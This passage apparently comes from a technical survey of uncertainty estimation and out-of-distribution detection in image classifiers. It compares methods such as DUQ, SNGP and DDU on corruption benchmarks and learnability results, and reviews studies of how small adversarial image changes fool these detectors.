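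For CIFAR-10, Van Amersfoort and colleagues choose the weight at which DUQ's uncertainty best separates right from wrong predictions. This rule needs no extra data, but it assumes that misclassified ID images resemble OOD images. Many misclassified images are merely ambiguous, and the researchers mention that some CIFAR-10 cats and dogs are indistinguishable at 32 by 32 pixels. The rule therefore partly favors weights that make DUQ better at detecting ambiguity. The weight it selected still worked well on SVHN.

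Postels and colleagues used validation loss to choose the settings for every method. This switched off DUQ's penalty and led to spectral norm bounds of 6 or 7 for SNGP and DDU, far above the value of 1 at which the theoretical lower limit disappears. Validation loss measures only how well a network predicts the labels of ID inputs, so choosing settings by it does not favor those that keep unfamiliar inputs apart.

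### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Choosing a setting by the model's errors conflates whether an input is unfamiliar with whether the prediction is wrong. A classifier may get a blurred 3 wrong even though it is a familiar kind of input. It may also recognize the dog in a slightly foggy photograph that is unlike the training data.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues distinguished two kinds of test. One uses inputs that belong to none of the classes, so every prediction is wrong. The other distorts ordinary test images step by step while the correct label stays the same. As the distortion increases, accuracy falls gradually, and a useful uncertainty estimate should rise. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five levels each.

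They found that temperature scaling, a common correction, worked for mild distortions, but the calibration error rose sharply for strong ones, where ensembles did better. Temperature scaling divides the class scores by a constant chosen on validation images, so that confidence matches accuracy. When distortion is strong, a user who accepts every prediction above 90% confidence can therefore get many more errors than expected from the validation images.

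Tests that combine out-of-distribution detection with error detection can hide the difference between them. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' rejection test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, all 26,000 predictions for SVHN's house numbers counted as wrong, as did about 700 predictions for CIFAR-10 images. House numbers therefore made up about 97% of the errors, and a score could do well by separating them from CIFAR-10 images, even if it were no help in finding the misclassified CIFAR-10 images.

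### Errors under gradual corruption

Postels and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty from single-pass methods can identify wrong predictions. They trained 50-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five runs per method, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain the ordinary test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels. For each kind of corruption, they computed AUROC over all levels, including the clean images, and then averaged the results. AUROC here is the chance that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a right one. They call this calibration, but it measures only how the uncertainties are ranked, since most of these methods don't output an uncertainty that can be read as a probability.

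They also tested networks that assign a class to every pixel in street scenes. One test used Cityscapes-C, a set of corrupted photographs of city streets, and the other used images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In the CARLA test, the networks trained on midday scenes, and the test scenes became steadily rainier, or darker until the sun was below the horizon.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | Simulated driving |
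|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | – | – |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Dropout sampling and ensembles, which need several passes, did best overall. SNGP was the best single-pass method on all four datasets. Postels and colleagues state that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy, but the two were level in simulated driving. DUQ did slightly worse than softmax entropy, and DDU did much worse. DDU scored 0.467 in simulated driving, which means its uncertainty was slightly lower for pixels it got wrong than for pixels it got right.

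In the darkest scenes, the networks labelled the whole sky as "building", and the softmax network, judged by its entropy, was the most confident in this error. In the example images, SNGP, MIR and dropout sampling gave the sky higher uncertainty.

### Why density is a poor guide to errors

DDU's density depends on how close an input's features are to the training data, not on how much more likely one class is than the others. In the two-class example from the section on DDU, suppose that ambiguous training examples have widened both classes, so that each has a standard deviation of 0.5 along $h_1$. An input on the decision boundary at (0, 0) then has a log density of −1.9, and its prediction is no better than chance. An input at (3, 0) has a log density of −9.1, because it lies four standard deviations beyond the centre of class A. If the corruption has only moved it farther from the boundary,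 its prediction is very probably right. Density ranks (3, 0) as far more uncertain than (0, 0), while softmax entropy ranks the two correctly.

Postels and colleagues explain this in general terms by saying that features carry information about the input that is irrelevant to whether the prediction is correct. They add that ensembles and dropout sampling can show how much a prediction depends on the particular weights that training produced, but a single network with fixed weights can't.

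The explanation doesn't account for all of DDU's result. MIR and DCU also fit one Gaussian per class, yet on CIFAR-10-C they did slightly better than softmax entropy and far better than DDU. Postels and colleagues' version of DDU was unusually weak at OOD detection, so its features may have been poor. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* had found that, at most thresholds on undistorted photographs from Pascal VOC, DDU's density matched errors better than softmax entropy, dropout sampling or an ensemble did.

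Mukhoti and colleagues' earlier paper contains a reply to this criticism. DDU uses density only to detect unfamiliar inputs and uses softmax entropy to detect ambiguous ones, so ranking errors by density alone tests only half of the method.

This defence is fair for ordinary ID images, where softmax entropy can catch ambiguous cases, but weaker for corrupted ones. Mukhoti and colleagues hold that ambiguity is meaningful only for ID inputs, so DDU flags a low-density foggy photograph whether or not the prediction is right. That may be the safe choice, but a system that must keep working in fog will discard many correct predictions.

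Mukhoti and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-C, but to test whether a method can distinguish corrupted images from clean ones. DDU did this better than the other single-pass methods. Detecting corrupted images and detecting wrong predictions can give very different results. Suppose half of the images are clean, with 95% accuracy, and half are corrupted, with 70% accuracy. If a detector gives every corrupted image the same score and every clean image the same lower score, its AUROC is 1 for corruption but only 0.72 for errors, because it can't distinguish right predictions from wrong ones within either half.

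### Comparison with a known uncertainty

Neither OOD detection nor error detection shows whether an uncertainty estimate is accurate, because the true uncertainty is normally unknown. Wizgall and colleagues could compute it for their tables with randomly generated target functions. For their main ranking of 17 methods, they defined epistemic uncertainty at an input as

$$\text{variance of the plausible functions} + (\text{prediction} - \text{their average})^2.$$

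If the functions that fit the training data average 3 at some input, with a variance of 0.5, and the model predicts 4, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.5 + (4 − 3)² = 1.5. The second term increases the uncertainty when the model is confidently wrong where the data would have allowed a better prediction.

The benchmark has 312 tasks with ten repetitions each. It combines the 13 tables with three families of random functions, four noise patterns and two ways of choosing the training inputs. In half the tasks, the training data excludes the 20% of inputs farthest from the centre, so the models have to extrapolate.

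The rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The two best methods were SNGP-Het (0.65), a version of SNGP for regression that also models noise, and VLGP, another method based on Gaussian processes. They also estimated the noise best. One of the three families of random functions was a Gaussian process, which could have favoured them, but the best methods were the same for all three families.

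The result supports SNGP more strongly than do the corruption tests, in which it did worse than ensembles and dropout sampling on most datasets. But the tasks are all tabular regression, with 4 to 21 inputs and fewer than 5,000 training examples. Distances between such inputs are much more meaningful than distances between photographs. The benchmark also doesn't test DUQ's centroid distance or DDU's density.

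Even the best uncertainty estimates correlated only weakly with individual errors, measured as the squared difference between the prediction and the function that generated the data. A model can be close to that function by luck in a region without data, where an accurate uncertainty estimate should still be high. Every method also followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so the estimates tended to leave out the method's own bias.

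Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether the methods that estimate uncertainty best are the ones that detect OOD inputs best. They measured agreement between the two rankings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 means unrelated. For red wines against white ones, agreement was 0.89. When they compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, agreement fell to between 0.49 and 0.64. A high AUROC on a far-OOD dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method's uncertainty is accurate in general.

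## When unfamiliar inputs produce familiar features

No distance formula can flag an unfamiliar input that has the same features as a training input. Training causes some of these matches, because class labels don't determine which differences between inputs a network should keep. Someone can also create a match deliberately by altering an input until its features look familiar.

### What the labels leave open

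In the DUQ paper's example, the label depends only on $x_1$. The right response to an input with $x_2 = 1000$ depends on whether $x_2$ is a medical reading or the temperature on a distant planet. The training data is identical in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only this data must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues find it natural to prefer a generative model's decision to flag the input because such values of $x_2$ are rare. They also warn that sensitivity to $x_2$ can reduce accuracy, because the network must represent changes that may have nothing to do with the label. Designers who know that a difference is irrelevant can build the network to ignore it. Convolutional layers, for instance, treat an object much the same wherever it appears in the image. This helps the classifier but makes an unusual position harder to detect.

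### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this problem affects every detector built on a classifier's features. Such a detector measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, but the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained only on in-distribution classes may not have learned what distinguishes the two distributions.

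In their simplest experiment, an 18-layer residual network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of the test images correctly. When they used dogs as OOD data, the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Nothing in the training task required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs. The classifier is deliberately narrow, though, and a network trained on all ten classes would have had to learn that difference.

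To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues used two residual networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out features. A real detector never has OOD features to train on, but even with them the classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder datasets. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method.

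A linear classifier's AUROC is not a strict bound on that of distance scores, because the classifier can only draw a flat boundary. Suppose ID features cluster at −2 and 2, and OOD features cluster at 0. A linear score gets an AUROC of about 0.5, but the distance to the nearest ID centroid separates the groups perfectly. The linear classifier still gives a reasonable estimate of what the features allow, especially with hundreds of dimensions.

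### Useful directions differ between datasets

Even when the features separate ID from OOD inputs, the detector has to use the right directions in feature space. Li and colleagues tested this by computing the main directions of variation in the ID and OOD features together and keeping the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier.

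The selected directions did not transfer to other datasets. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside standard ImageNet, improved detection on that set but made it considerably worse on textures and on the nature photographs of iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to remove irrelevant directions using ID data alone, performed little or no better than the plain distance in the transformers.

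The 10-point gain is an optimistic estimate of what better selection could achieve, because the researchers used the OOD test data to choose the directions. Even without OOD data, Bolluyt and Comaniciu improved detection in most of their comparisons by using ID features to find and drop low-variance directions. This rule works when the dropped directions contain mostly noise, but researchers can't confirm that from the ID data.

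### A better density can be a worse detector

DDU treats a low density as evidence that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is OOD are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs. A density model estimates only $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. Ranking inputs by it is optimal if OOD inputs are spread evenly over feature space, but not in general.

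Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID values that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values with mean 2 and the same spread. The model is a normal density whose centre can be moved:

| Centre of the model | Fit to the ID data | AUROC, OOD mean at 2 | AUROC, OOD mean at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| far to the left | very poor | 0.921 | 0.079 |

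The badly fitted model flags only large values, so it detects OOD inputs better than the exact model when they lie to the right, but fails completely when they lie to the left. The exact model is the safer choice when we don't know where OOD inputs lie.

The same conflict appeared in real features. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class, with a shared covariance matrix, to the ImageNet features of a 50-layer residual network. As they gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the fit to the ID data steadily worsened and the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. The varying feature lengths that Müller and Hein found in some ImageNet networks may partly explain this.

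Which inputs count as OOD also depends on what the user wants to detect. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of dogs and cats, split evenly among 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. An accurate density over breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog looks far more unusual than any cat. That difference is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals, and a coarser description that ignores breed would work better.

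### Does a distance constraint avoid the problem?

Li and colleagues' experiments use ordinary networks. A bi-Lipschitz constraint is meant to keep information that the labels don't require, so it could in principle prevent the overlap between dogs and cats. But in practice, it preserves distances between images measured pixel by pixel, and by that measure a photograph of a dog is probably about as far from the nearest training image as a new photograph of a cat is. Even a network that preserved these distances perfectly would give dogs different features from cats but put them no farther from the training data than new cats, so a distance score wouldn't distinguish them.

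The constraint also doesn't separate differences that matter from those that don't. Postels and colleagues point out that it relies on a fixed distance between inputs, and that the network may discard useful information or be overly sensitive depending on which distance is chosen. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both normally vary by about 1. A network that preserves distances exactly puts an input with $x_2 = 1000$ about 1,000 away from the training data, whether $x_2$ is a medical reading or a planet's temperature. If $x_2$ is recorded in units a thousand times larger, the same input has $x_2 = 1$ and is about 1 away. The Mahalanobis distance can correct for units because it divides by the variation in each direction, but SNGP's kernel uses the same length scale in every direction.

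A Gaussian process has the same limitation. In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) prove for two classes that its uncertainty is high when an input is unlike every training input. They add that it can't detect OOD inputs if the kernel overestimates how similar they are to the training inputs. In SNGP and DUE, the kernel compares learned features, so feature collapse causes this overestimate.

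Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs, because it should shrink as ID data accumulates, while OOD inputs stay just as foreign. They trained a last layer with a Laplace approximation to recognize aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and its OOD detection got worse as the training set grew. The objection applies to SNGP, whose variance can shrink even where there is no data. It is weaker against DUE, whose variance stays high far from the data. But DUE measures that distance in feature space, so it still needs features that separate OOD inputs from ID ones.

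Other training methods preserve information without using pixel distances. Postels and colleagues group together networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs, networks that learn to tell individual images apart (such as DCU), and invertible networks. These networks are less likely to lose the difference between a cat and a dog, but the detector still needs a way to determine which retained differences matter.

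### What broad pretraining changes

Training on more varied data is a more direct remedy, because a network that has learned to distinguish many kinds of object keeps more of the relevant differences. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) used a large vision transformer, pretrained on a broad image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis distance in its feature space separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.980, slightly above a human benchmark of about 0.96. The Wide ResNet that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch had scored 0.749 on the same pair.

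Progress is slower on ImageNet. When Li and colleagues set the softmax confidence threshold to accept 95% of ID images, a 50-layer residual network missed 77% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The largest DINOv2 transformer, trained on images from across the internet, still missed 56%. Even with this transformer's features, their linear classifier had an AUROC below 95%, and the best practical detector did much worse.

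Pretraining also makes test results harder to interpret. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a sudden jump in AUROC among those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with hardly any change in accuracy. The test set, ImageNet-OOD, consists of images from ImageNet-21k, so these networks had already been trained on the classes that the test treats as unfamiliar. A user whose inputs resemble the pretraining data may benefit in the same way, but the result doesn't show how the networks would handle inputs unlike that data.

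Training the classifier on OOD examples has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in that class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### When detection can be learned at all

Learning theorists have asked which assumptions make OOD detection possible. They call OOD detection learnable for a set of ID–OOD pairs if a single algorithm, trained only on ID samples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error on every pair as the number of training samples grows.

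*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm trained only on ID samples can approach the best achievable performance for every pair of ID and OOD distributions. The difficulty arises where ID and OOD inputs overlap, because the best decision there depends on how common OOD inputs are, which can't be estimated from ID samples.

Fang and colleagues show that even when ID and OOD data don't overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for families of detectors with limited flexibility, which normally include neural networks of a fixed size. For fully connected networks, it is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. With a single ID class, the family of detectors would also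 have to contain practically every way of dividing these images into ID and OOD. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. They also prove that detection is learnable under some narrower conditions, and take these to cover far-OOD images, which clearly differ from the ID data in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, respond to this pessimism with a weaker definition of learnability, in which the amount of data needed may depend on the particular ID distribution, as long as it is finite. They prove that a lack of overlap between ID and OOD data is still not enough for learnability, even with unlimited flexibility. However many ID samples the algorithm sees, infinitely many ID–OOD pairs fit them, and the OOD inputs may lie in the gaps between the samples.

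Detection becomes learnable if every OOD input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every ID input. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an input only if no pair consistent with the training data could have produced it as an OOD input. Under this assumption, the algorithm is a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training input and flags the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fills the ID region.

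Filling that region may take an enormous amount of data. Dividing an $n$-dimensional ball of diameter $10\tau$ into pieces, so that any two points in the same piece lie within $\tau$ of each other, takes at least $10^n$ pieces. That is 100 in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. In the worst case, the training data needs an example in most of them. Real features are usually concentrated in a much smaller part of the space, so a detector may need far fewer examples.

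The two researchers suggest that practical detectors work because real data often has such a gap, for instance in the feature space of a suitably trained network. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results. Their network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had no gap between cats and dogs in its feature space, and the training data could not have revealed this. The two researchers also prove learnability without a gap in some cases, for example when the two distributions don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

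### Why small changes can move features a long way

Altering an unfamiliar input can give it familiar features. A distance score depends on thousands of pixel values, and small changes to them can add up to a large effect if they all move the score in the same direction. Suppose changing any one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step changes the distance to the nearest centroid by 0.001. If every value changes by one step at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the distance typically changes by 0.001 × √3,072, or about 0.06. If every change is chosen to reduce the distance, it falls by about 3.1, or 55 times as much, even though the image looks the same.

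Ordinary noise almost never lines up like this, so good results on noisy images are little evidence that a detector can resist deliberate changes. The effect also grows with resolution. A 384 by 384 pixel image has 442,368 values, so coordinated changes have about 665 times the effect of random ones. This is consistent with Fort's finding that detectors were harder to fool at lower resolution.

### What an upper limit would certify

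The upper bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition could in principle protect a detector against small changes to its input. If the feature extractor stretches distances by at most a factor of $L_2$, changing an image by a distance $\varepsilon$ moves its features by at most $L_2\varepsilon$, so the distance to the nearest centroid also changes by at most $L_2\varepsilon$. An input whose distance exceeds the threshold by a margin $m$ therefore stays flagged under every change smaller than $m/L_2$.

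The limits for residual networks are too loose to make this useful. The table uses 12 residual blocks, a margin of 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1. In the table, $a$ is the limit on how much each block's correction can stretch distances. One brightness step changes a pixel value by 0.0039.

| $a$ | Upper limit $L_2$ | Changes certified as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | up to 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 130 | up to 0.0077 |
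| 0.9 | 2,213 | up to 0.00045 |
| 6 | 14 billion | up to 0.00000000007 |

Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step moves the image a distance of 0.22. Only the guarantee in the first row covers a change that large. At $a = 0.9$, the guarantee doesn't cover even a one-step change to a single value. Larger margins would help, but they would have to grow as fast as the limit. A trained network probably stretches distances much less than the limit allows, but a guarantee can't be based on that.

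DDU's density weakens the guarantee further because it depends on the Mahalanobis distance, which divides movement in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction. If the smallest standard deviation is 0.01, a small movement of the features in that direction counts a hundred times as much as it would in Euclidean distance. DUQ's gradient penalty limits how fast the output changes only very close to training inputs, so it gives no guarantee for OOD inputs.

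A useful certificate requires a network designed for it. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) build networks whose layers can't increase the distance between two inputs. They train the network to estimate how far an input lies inside or outside the region occupied by the training data, using artificial points outside that region as the opposing class. The score can then change by no more than the input does, so a guaranteed minimum AUROC can be calculated directly from the ordinary scores.

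The five ID and five OOD scores from the first section have an AUROC of 0.88. If they came from such a network, altering each OOD image by a distance of up to 0.12 could lower its score by at most 0.12. Lowering all five OOD scores by 0.12 and recounting the pairs gives an AUROC of 0.80, so no alteration of that size can reduce the AUROC below 0.80.

Béthune and colleagues report that their detector is competitive with other methods on tabular data and images, and much harder to fool. But the detector approximates straight-line distance between inputs, and its robustness certificate doesn't make that distance more meaningful for photographs.

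### Detection rates on altered inputs

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, tested three of the distance-aware methods directly. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and altered SVHN house numbers slightly, with full knowledge of each network. A system rejects an image if no class reaches a set confidence. These are the shares of house numbers rejected, for the smallest alteration tested:

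| Method | Before alteration | After alteration |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% |

All three rejected fewer house numbers, and SNGP accepted nearly all of them. The ranking is less certain because the methods' outputs are on different scales, and Zeng and colleagues had to convert some to probabilities before applying a threshold. Ensembles of networks trained to resist altered inputs could also be fooled. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) likewise found that small changes quickly degraded DUQ's uncertainty on OOD inputs.

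Broad pretraining doesn't prevent this. Fort altered 128 CIFAR-10 images by at most one brightness step per pixel value and tested them on the vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100:

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.943 | 0.275 |

The altered OOD images usually looked more familiar than real ID images when scored by plain Mahalanobis distance or softmax confidence. Relative Mahalanobis distance was the most robust, and averaging several detectors also helped. Fort could also make ID images look OOD, so someone could use the same weakness to trigger many false alarms.

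In 2018, Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector on meaningless images designed to have a small distance to a class and concluded that it was robust, but later results contradict this. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied images with large, clearly visible changes that the network still assigns to their original class. On an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence flagged none of them. As long as the changes were made without regard to the detector, the Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, compared with 70% of genuine house numbers.

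Changes designed to evade the detector cut its detection rate from 100% to 0%, and the network still chose the original class at least 99% of the time. Three other setups also failed: detectors fitted to different training data, detectors with a separate covariance matrix for each class, as in DDU, and a network trained to resist small changes. Five people tested on images with changes of about this size recognized only 9% of them, so features close to a class centroid don't guarantee that the image resembles the class.

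Borji's networks had no distance constraint. A strong lower limit on feature distance would rule out such images, because an image far from every training image would also have features far from theirs. But Borji's changes had a length of about 12, and with 12 residual blocks and $a = 0.5$, the limit guarantees only that an image that far from every training image has features at least 0.003 away from theirs.
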